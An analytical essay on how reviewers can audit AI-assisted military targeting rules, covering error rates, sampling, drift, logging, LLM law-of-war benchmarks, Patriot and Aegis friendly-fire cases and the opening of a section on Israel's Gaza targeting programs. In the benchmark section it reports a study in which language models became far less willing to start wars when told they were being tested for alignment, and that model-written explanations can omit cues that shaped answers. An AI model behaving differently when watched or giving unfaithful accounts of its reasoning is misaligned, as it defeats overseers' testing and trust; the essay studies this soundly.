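Reviewers can trace a rule to its legal sources or search it for conflicts only if it is written in clauses. Most of the radar rule is, but the condition "classified as a military radar" may depend on millions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Even with access to those numbers, no lawyer could tell from them what the weapon will attack.

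A deep-learning system determines on its own which features of the raw data to use. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) explains that it can draw distinctions its trainers could not have written down. Armies want such systems for this ability, which is also why nobody can read the rule afterwards.

Reviewers therefore have to audit a learned rule indirectly. They can examine the labels on the training data, the features the model receives, the threshold, the error rates for different places and groups, and the system's behaviour in test scenarios.

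Reviewers can start with the labels. Somebody decided whether each training photograph showed a military radar, and reviewers need to know what evidence that person had. A second team can label a few hundred of the photographs without seeing the original answers. If the two teams disagree about 8 per cent of them, an error rate of 2 per cent measured against the first team's labels is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The model may also have learned to recognise fences if most of the military examples stood behind them.

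Features raise a legal question because many are only proxies for what makes someone a lawful target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, gives the example of a uniform, which is usually a very good proxy. Where fighters wear no uniform, a system may combine many weak proxies. Media reports that Wolf cites mention frequent changes of phone or address, and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. In one of Wolf's invented examples, a person with all ten features of a profile has a 90 per cent probability of being a member of the group, and a person with eight has a 70 per cent probability.

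Even if reviewers cannot follow how a model combines its inputs, they can read the list of inputs and ask who besides the targets would have each feature. In a war, for example, many displaced families change address repeatedly. Removing a suspect feature may not help, because other features can carry the same information. Wolf imagines training data in which most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The model may learn to recognise the first group by its dress, then flag civilians when the army uses it in a place where everyone dresses that way.

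### Base rates and thresholds

The radar classifier was right 98 per cent of the time on an invented front line but only 49 per cent of the time on a busy coast, where military radars were rare. A search for members of an armed group is usually more like the coastal case, because few of the people being searched are members.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people live in an area and 10,000 of them belong to the group. A system finds 90 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 9,000 people correctly and 9,900 incorrectly, so only 48 per cent of its flags are correct. The formula is the same as for the radars. If *b* is the share of the population that belongs to the group, *s* the share of members the system finds, and *f* the share of other people it flags, then the share of correct flags is

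*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Cutting *f* to 0.1 per cent leaves 990 false flags and raises the share of correct ones to 90 per cent. But that assumes the system still finds 90 per cent of the members, which would take a better model or better data. Raising the threshold on the same model lowers *f* and *s* together. With invented but fairly typical figures, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Members flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
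|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,600 | 29,700 | 24% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| High | 7,000 | 990 | 88% |

A commander who is running out of targets might move from the middle threshold to the low one. The system then flags 600 more members and 19,800 more people who are not members, so about 3 per cent of the added people are members. The figure for the whole list is 24 per cent, which hides how much less accurate the additions are. Anyone asked to approve a lower threshold should ask what share of the people it would add are likely to be members.

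Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution an attacker can take, because without that measurement nobody can judge whether a remedy is worth the military disadvantage it causes. If 20% of flags are wrong, a change that halves the errors removes 100 wrong names from every 1,000 flagged. If 1% are wrong, the same change removes five, and a commander has a better case for calling it impractical.

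The phrase "false-positive rate" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of non-members whom the system flags, which is 1 per cent in the example with a million people, or the share of flagged people who are not members, which is 52 per cent. Wolf defines the rate in the first sense but uses it in the second in the worked examples. That slip need not undermine a careful legal article, but a commander who is told "1 per cent" in a briefing and thinks it means that 99 in 100 flags are correct could approve thousands of attacks on civilians. Reviewers should always ask which group the percentage refers to.

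### What a sample can and cannot find

To measure these rates, staff have to check some of the system's answers. Suppose they pick 300 flagged people at random, investigate them and find that 30 are not members. The estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a margin at the usual 95 per cent level of

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300) ≈ 3.4 percentage points.

On a list of 20,000 names, that means about 1,300 to 2,700 wrong names. Israel reportedly relied on a similar sample check before widely using Lavender, a system that rates residents of Gaza as possible militants.

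Finding no errors in a sample of 300 targets does not rule out an error rate near 1 per cent. If the true rate is 1 per cent, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that 300 checks will find no errors (0.99³⁰⁰). Rarer faults are even easier to miss. Suppose the model mistakes one unusual type of ambulance for a military vehicle, and this affects one target in 1,000. The chance that a sample of 300 contains no such case is 74 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰). Staff would need to check about 3,000 targets to have a 95 per cent chance of including one, and the reviewer would then have to recognise the ambulance.

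Dividing the sample into smaller groups also quickly leaves reviewers with few checks in each. If only 12 of the 300 checks come from one town and all 12 are correct, the error rate there could still be as high as 22 per cent. Staff can check more cases from the places where they expect errors, then adjust the overall average to account for the extra checks. They shouldn't favour the cases with the clearest video, because the model probably found those easiest too.

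### Staging the rare cases

Testers can also create rare situations instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. Several recent studies have done this with language models, which armed forces have begun to use for planning.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 90 simulated crises, 30 for each model. In each run, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and air strikes. Five of the possible targets were purely civilian, including a hospital and a refugee camp. The list named them plainly, so a model that struck the hospital had not misidentified it.

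| Model | Runs with at least one civilian target struck | Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

The average expected civilian death toll from strikes on civilian targets and on "dual-use" ones, such as bridges and power stations, also rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after one question would not have shown this increase.

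Even LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes per run are about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions a run can contain. Fifteen of the 30 options were attacks, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and no human officers played the same game for comparison. The death tolls are averages of three historical incidents for each type of target. Each model had only 30 runs, so Gemini-2.5's five bad runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 34 per cent. All three models are now old, but a force could repeat the method on any model it was thinking of buying.

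Two benchmarks from 2026 test legal judgement more directly. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, wrote 519 multiple-choice questions from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and gave them to 21 models. Average scores ran from about 81 to 95 per cent. One question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct option restates the proportionality rule, while the wrong ones state that any civilian death makes an attack unlawful, or that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can answer correctly by recognising a sentence from the manual. Applying the rule is harder, because someone has to estimate the number of civilian deaths and judge the target's military value. The models did worse where they had to weigh competing values, and Johns and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence that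 a model is ready for autonomous use.

The other benchmark, *WARBENCH*, requires models to produce a plan of action instead of choosing among answers. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. Three military lawyers wrote the checklists for scoring the plans, but three of the nine language models under test did the scoring. The checklists limit how much this matters, though it would be better to use judges that were not being tested.

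The benchmark also shows why a model's refusal is a poor sign of legal judgement. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. The violence was similar in both, so the filters apparently reacted to the politics.

A harder problem is that models may behave differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, varying five facts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Across 12,800 answers, adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 100. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims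 had the most influence on 12 of the 20 when it was added.

The experiment makes a good test result weaker evidence of good behaviour in service, although it concerned starting wars rather than choosing targets, and few real tests are announced so bluntly. Auditors can reduce the problem by running their scenarios through the ordinary interface, in the wording staff use at work, and comparing the answers with those from an announced test.

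### When the world moves away from the test

A detector's test results may not hold under other conditions. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes that make software worse at finding vehicles from the air: the weather and surroundings, the layout of towns and roads, the types of vehicle, and the camera's resolution and angle. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025) built simulated aerial datasets for six kinds of weather and trained a detector on each, so that researchers can measure how detectors perform when the test weather differs from the training weather.

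*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that modern detectors lose accuracy in new places. It also reports that the images in DOTAv2, a respected public collection for testing aerial detectors, come mostly from certain places and periods. A high score on such a collection can mislead because it may partly reflect where the images came from.

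Engineers call a loss of accuracy as conditions change "drift". *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines several causes in terms that also apply to targeting. The inputs may change, as when snow covers the radars. The mix of objects may change, as when the force moves from the front line to the coast. The surroundings may also change, as when a model trained on images of military lorries on dirt tracks has to identify them in city streets.

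Software can watch for some of these changes by comparing new images with the training data. It doesn't need correct answers, so it can run all the time. But it detects only differences in how the images look, and some of the worst changes aren't visible. For example, it would miss the change in the surrendered radar that now guides relief flights, because the radar looks the same as before.

Monitoring also takes time to raise an alarm. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates monitoring tools partly by this delay, which can matter a great deal if the system keeps recommending targets in the meantime. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets a day, and its error rate jumps from 2 to 8 per cent. Staff can verify five randomly chosen targets a day, and raise the alarm if they find at least four errors in 50 checks. After ten days,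 there is only about a 57 per cent chance that they have raised it, and the system has recommended about 80 wrong targets. Setting the alarm at two errors would catch the change sooner, but it would also go off about a quarter of the time if the error rate had stayed at 2 per cent, and people would probably start to ignore it.

Some newer systems can drift even when the war does not change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how well they suit AI agents, which are programs that plan their own steps, use other software and remember earlier work. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses with actual sightings, and the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart. The agent's memory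 has changed how it behaves, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has updated the software. The researchers found that monitoring is more mature for data than for the behaviour of agents, and that re-testing usually follows declared software releases.

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, so their argument is mostly an inference from how agents work. But the problem may arise before experiments are done, because in June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a capability meant to have agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry condition and an owner, which would also help with ordinary classifiers.

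### Re-testing and reconstruction

After an update, reviewers should run the new version on the old test cases and compare the results case by case, because an unchanged average can hide a new fault. Suppose the old and new models each get 20 pictures out of 1,000 wrong, but 15 of the new model's errors are vehicles in hospital car parks that the old model got right. Reviewers should reject that update even though the overall score hasn't changed. The test set also needs fresh cases, or developers will gradually tune the model to the old ones.

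*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), which works through the purchase of an imaginary targeting system, reports that the Pentagon's instruction on testing favours automated data collection and reusable test scripts. Supplementary guidance sets out the more specific expectations about AI metrics and operating conditions.

Changes that sound purely technical need tests too. *WARBENCH* includes small models that could run on a laptop in the field. The legal compliance of one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent when the researchers stored its internal numbers with 4 bits each instead of 16, without retraining it or changing its instructions. An engineer might describe such a change as making the model fit the hardware, and not think to tell a lawyer.

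If a strike goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the system did. A useful log would hold at least:

- the exact version of the model, the threshold and the no-strike list in use
- the inputs as they stood at that moment, including the age of each record
- the score, and what the operator's screen actually displayed
- who approved, rejected or changed the recommendation, and when
- for an agent, the contents of its memory.

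Logs should preserve the input data as they stood when the system produced its output. People are most likely to skimp on this because storing old data is expensive. But if staff correct a database the day after a strike and no earlier copy exists, the system will appear to have had good information when it did not. Re-running the software may not reproduce the original output, since some models give different answers to the same input. Logs should also include a sample of the cases that fell below the threshold, so that auditors can work out how a different threshold would have changed the results.

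A targeting system should keep records at least as detailed as those from Chupilkin's experiment, which is a modest example of good practice. Each record includes the time, a fingerprint of the question, the model requested, the model actually used and the raw reply.

### What explanations can add

A log shows that a vessel scored 0.93 as a warship but not why. Explanation software is meant to show the reason, often with a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture that marks the areas that most influenced the score. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a submarine crew whose software cannot determine whether a boat is civilian or military. The heatmap shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score, and the crew can see that the vessel is a fishing boat.

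This is an illustration from a sensor manufacturer and a research institute, not a trial. It is a favourable example because the software had already warned the crew that it was unsure. If it had given a wrong answer with high confidence, they might never have opened the heatmap. A heatmap also shows which parts of an image the model relied on but not how it interpreted them, so the crew would have learned very little from one that highlighted the whole hull.

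Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which is convenient but may mislead. Research that Chupilkin cites has found that these explanations can leave out cues that affected the answer. Asking for reasoning may still be worthwhile, because *WARBENCH* found that models committed fewer violations when they reasoned before answering. But an auditor needs an accurate account of the model's reasoning, which better reasoning does not guarantee.

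Explanations are probably most useful for suggesting possible problems to test. If the harpoon seems to be the problem, engineers can paint it out of 200 pictures of fishing boats and measure any drop in the scores, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on an explanation that only sounds plausible.

Some obstacles to auditing have nothing to do with neural networks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists official secrecy, manufacturers' secrets, missing documents and lack of time or training among the causes of opacity. Heatmaps don't help when a contractor refuses to reveal the training data, but a purchase contract could require disclosure.

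### Where the right answers come from

To calculate any error rate, auditors must compare the system's answers with the truth, or with what somebody has recorded as the truth. Unlike a bank, which eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, an army often never finds out whether a man it killed was a fighter, and its records are likely to err in its own favour.

Suppose a force strikes 1,000 people its system flagged, and 100 of them are civilians. Staff record each person as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, and investigators do so for 20 of the civilians. The official error rate is then 2 per cent, while the real rate is 10 per cent. If the developer retrains the model on those records, it will learn from 80 dead civilians labelled as fighters. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes a similar problem in ordinary object detection, where models trained on labels produced by earlier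 models can inherit and amplify those earlier models' biases.

The examples of real fighters are also skewed, because they include only members the army's intelligence service has already found, who may have been careless with their phones. A model that finds 90 per cent of these members may find far fewer of the careful ones, and nobody has a list of careful members to test it on.

Human Rights Watch warns that data from another war may be unsuitable for testing a system in this one. It also objects to deploying the system to find out whether it works, since the test subjects would be real people. The organisation wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards. No peacetime test can reproduce the next war, as armies will point out, but that doesn't mean the missing evidence has to come from strikes.

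Reviewers can compare the number of people a system flags with the estimated size of the group it is looking for, which requires no information about any individual. In the example with a million people, the system flagged 18,900. If intelligence officers estimate that the group has 10,000 members, at least 8,900 of the flags must be wrong, however good the sample looked. The estimate may be wrong, but anyone who rejects it has to justify a different one.

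A force can also run a new system for several weeks without acting on its recommendations. Analysts who don't know what the system recommended would investigate a random selection of the people or places it flagged, along with some it did not, using sources the model was never given. This is slow and occupies analysts the commander wants for other work. The large advantage is that the people are still alive, so analysts can keep watching them until they know who they are.

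## What do air-defence systems show about reviewing rules in service?

Some air-defence crews already rehearse their rules in much this way. When a US warship with the Aegis combat system reaches a new area, its crew turns on the automatic firing rules with the weapons disabled and watches how the system responds, as Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). The US Navy has used Aegis since 1983, and the US Army has used Patriot, a land-based missile system, since 1984, so the two services have about four decades of experience with rules that let a computer start an attack. Aegis crews write many of their own rules, but in 2003 Patriot crews had to use the rules they were given, and they shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks.

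### A Tornado that fitted the profile of a missile

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it began its descent to an air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, as the Harpy does. Most of the public detail comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry.

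Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic challenge called IFF (identification friend or foe). The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. As an example with invented figures, suppose one missile dives steeply at 3,000 kilometres an hour and another descends gently at 800. A profile that covers both may also fit a jet coming in to land. If the enemy has only the fast missile, staff can remove the slow one from the profile so that the jet no longer matches.

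The RAF inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Tighter criteria might miss a missile that Iraq had bought in secret. But the people who programmed the criteria years earlier could not have known what missiles Iraq would have or how many friendly jets would be overhead, so someone who knew both should have decided how tight to make them.

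Several other things went wrong. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the encrypted IFF challenge, had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it at the battery. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and knew little about the wider airspace. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the Patriots' positions.

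The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army analysis, puts the sequence from classification to destruction at three minutes.

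The missing reply made an attack on the Tornado more likely, although neither a hostile missile nor an aircraft with a broken transponder would reply. Missing information has the same effect when a no-strike list fails to load.

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile, so a rule that might have protected it as an aircraft did not apply. Captain Ben Martinez, a Patriot battery commander, explained the rule in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*: crews could not engage an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its IFF had failed. Reviewers should look for safeguards that depend on the classification they are supposed to check.

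US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had examined the individual target and still killed two allies. Disciplining them would not have changed the criteria.

### A safeguard that changed the meaning of an order

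*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what commanders did to get a second check before the Patriot air-defence system fired again, and how it failed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

Batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

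The false track came from radar interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Hawley, whose account is a little different, doubts that the crew ever knew they were shooting at a jet. On either account, three groups of people agreed on a target that was not there, and if they were all relying on the same faulty radar picture, their agreement was little more reliable than a single opinion.

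The standby procedure was a new targeting rule, and it seemed sensible because it added a human decision. But it also made "bring your launchers to ready" an order to fire, and the officer who gave that order either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. One rehearsal with the launchers disabled might well have exposed the problem.

### Faults that people already knew about

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding reports that nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Pilots also knew that Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft, and some feared flying near them. On 25 March, two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was killed.

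The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in skies full of other traffic, and the Army first fielded it with guidance against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed automatic mode against ballistic missiles because people could not manage those engagements in time. After the war, the Army was very pleased with Patriot, cut training and relied on crews with less experience. After the shootdowns, a warrant officer on the investigation team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted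 everything that happened".

The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with some reason. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. But two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, shot down coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the rate was one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. The Army had designed the automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but used them when there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

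An error this rare is almost impossible to find by counting shootdowns. The false classifications behind it were much more common, because they usually don't lead to a shootdown unless something else fails too. A force that logged every wrong lock and required an explanation for it would have had plenty of evidence before the war. In 2003, testers, pilots and a psychologist had the evidence, but none of them could change the rule.

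Ding blames the way the Army bought the system. Contractors settled the requirements early, and soldiers tried the product near the end, when changes were expensive. Scharre draws more on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little time to intervene. Perrow's theory fits the ghost track fairly well but is less convincing about the Tornado, since testers had found that fault and people had time to fix it.

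### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

On an Aegis ship, a computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons. It follows "doctrine statements", conditional rules that specify which objects the ship should react to and how much it may do without a person. An invented one might read: *if an object approaches the ship below 100 metres at more than 900 kilometres an hour and gives no IFF reply, engage it automatically.*

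Scharre describes four settings:

- **Manual.** People carry out the engagement themselves.
- **Semi-Auto.** The computer works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM.** The computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before anything launches.
- **Auto-Special.** The ship fires at whatever meets the conditions unless someone stops it.

Different statements can use different settings at the same time. A captain might allow Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which arrive with little warning, and only Auto SM against aircraft.

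Months before a deployment, a board of officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis starts drafting the statements. They consider the mission, the region and the weapons they expect to face, so a ship bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different rules from one bound for the western Pacific. The captain approves the final statements. The crew also tests how the statements overlap, because several may be active at once in a heavy attack.

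When a US Navy Aegis ship arrives on deployment, its crew runs the rules, known as weapons doctrine, again with the fire inhibit switch off so that the weapons have no power. Only the captain can activate the doctrine, or delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, described to Paul Scharre sailing in the Gulf for months with everything tested and ready but no doctrine active.

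Galluch's team also ran simulated engagements. A manual shot took less than a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. Even with Auto-Special on, an officer kept a hand on the key that disabled the weapons and turned it back after each launch. Some of the Navy's best-trained people gave this demonstration for a visiting writer, so it is better evidence of how the Navy wants crews to operate than of how a tired crew operates at night.

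| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | Designers, years earlier | The ship's officers and senior sailors, within software from contractors |
| Who understood them | Crews knew the operating modes but not always the reasons behind them | Many of the people using the rules had helped to write them |
| How crews rehearsed | Mostly routine drills on generic threats, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Tests before deployment and again on arrival, with weapons disabled |
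| Who could stop an attack | The crew, but automatic mode gave them few points at which to step in | The crew, with a key that cuts power to the weapons and a command to abort a missile in flight |

The officer who made the decision in the Tornado case was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, while Galluch had eighteen years of experience when he took command of a destroyer. That difference alone might explain much of the gap in safety, so the comparison cannot prove that writing the rules makes crews safer. Aegis crews also use their system every day at sea, while Patriot crews spend much of a deployment watching screens on which little happens. Patriot commanders also had a reason to keep training easy, because the Army judged them by how many trained crews they had ready.

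It is hard to question a rule without knowing why it is there. Army researchers found "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot crews, a form of automation bias. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if its manual calls for human control. The Pentagon had required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly twenty years, but in Hawley's experience simply having someone at the console was often enough to satisfy this requirement.

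### When the crew misreads the screen

The Aegis community is careful partly because the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing. But the crew, who were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

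Scharre thinks more automation might have saved the airliner. It was on a commercial route and its IFF was working, so a system following a well-written doctrine statement should not have fired at it. This is plausible, and it is a reason to doubt that adding a person always makes an attack safer. But it depends on the statement being well written, and the Tornado's crew died because of a badly written rule.

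"Human error" is also too simple an explanation for why the Vincennes shot down an airliner. According to Ding, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, sailors had to work out the rate in their heads or on a scratch pad, using altitude readings taken at different times. In another reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number passed to a US aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the US aircraft instead of the airliner.

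The Navy's 153-page official report mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA. Reviewers who examine only the firing rule and the person who fired can miss a fault in the display between them.

### How the Navy and Army run them now

Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened on an Aegis ship since the Vincennes. But on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea during an attack by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The ship's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Air Force Times's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at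 it.

Many of the problems found in the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, resembled those of a Patriot battery in 2003. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Its data link with other forces had been dropping out. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The jets appeared on its screens as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

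Investigators blamed the captain's decision to shoot, which was wrong given all the information available, and the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Since a person made that decision, the incident is not direct evidence against doctrine statements. However, it shows the limits of a rehearsal on arrival, because a crew may test its rules with a working IFF and then fight without one. A force could include the IFF's status in the rule, so that a failure raises an alarm and switches the affected statements back to manual. Crews would be uncomfortable with that switch during a missile attack, but it could help them avoid shooting at their own aircraft.

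The Navy then found the same IFF software problem across the fleet, spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. The admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending the report to dozens of units. This sort of after-action review can stop a fault from recurring on the next ship, but it came after more than 30 warships had been in combat in the region.

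After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the batteries. Similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017. By then the Army had added checks on engagement decisions and was teaching trainees how to question a classification. But it had barely lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Tests of new Patriot software were still producing incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the test script.

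### What carries over to targeting on land

Some of this experience applies almost directly to AI-based targeting on land. A unit can narrow a target profile to the enemy it is facing, run its targeting rules after each move without acting on the results, and require a named commander to activate the rules. It can also log false matches even when nobody gets hurt.

C-RAM, a land-based system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases, already works partly in this way. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting said that its computer receives constant updates on civilian and friendly flights and uses them to set the zones in which C-RAM may fire. Lawyers review the system periodically, and a commander decides when to turn it on and can turn it off at any time. The speaker knew of no reported harm to civilians in eleven years.

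But C-RAM's task is easier than finding fighters in a town with software. A mortar shell is military by nature and contains no people, and its flight path identifies it. No comparable measurement shows whether a family lives in a building or whether the man leaving it is a fighter. Air defenders sometimes face civilians too, as the crew of the Vincennes did, but airliners, unlike people on the ground, follow published routes and broadcast their identity.

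Air defenders also get better feedback than forces that use targeting software on land. A force knows roughly where its own aircraft were, and a pilot can report a Patriot radar lock after landing. A family wrongly flagged by targeting software will usually never find out, and has nobody to report the error to if it does. The near misses that would reveal a bad rule therefore mostly go unrecorded on land unless the force pays analysts to look for them.

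Learned rules are another obstacle, because a brigade staff cannot edit a neural network the way an Aegis crew can rewrite a speed limit in a doctrine statement within a day. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. Aegis is a partial exception, because its designers let the crew change many of the rules. Buyers of targeting software could request the same, but they would have to do it early.

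Scharre doubts that even the Aegis model would survive a major war. Crews learn from experience, most of it in peacetime, and an enemy will search for weaknesses that rehearsals did not reveal. An enemy on land can do this fairly easily, for example by moving fighters into vehicles that the classifier treats as civilian. Reviewers may then have to revise a profile within days, when they are least able to check the revision properly.

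Speed is also a weaker excuse on land, at least for planned strikes. The Patriot crew had to hurry because they believed a missile was heading for them, but a building on a target list is not an incoming threat. If the officer reviewing it has only a minute, that is usually because someone in the same army has decided how many targets to approve that day.

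## What did human review consist of in Israel's targeting in Gaza?

Israel's government wanted far more targets in Gaza than the army had ready. The war began after Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours later. The chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. He was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. According to its spokesperson, the army had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November. That was more than 400 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war.

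Israel's military used two targeting programs in Gaza: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which deals with buildings and other objects, and Lavender, which deals with people. Most of the public evidence about how staff used them comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence personnel. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation of the Gospel, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of the intelligence services. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the same magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, draws on interviews with six officers who had served in the war. The military denies the central claims of both investigations, and Sylvia (2025) notes that it has not let outsiders examine the programs.

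### The rules, according to the officers

The most important change was in whom the army would bomb at home, and it had little to do with software. In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, Israel bombed people at home with their families only if they were senior commanders, and officers assembled the evidence on each one by hand. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, whatever their rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it now had to identify and find tens of thousands of people.

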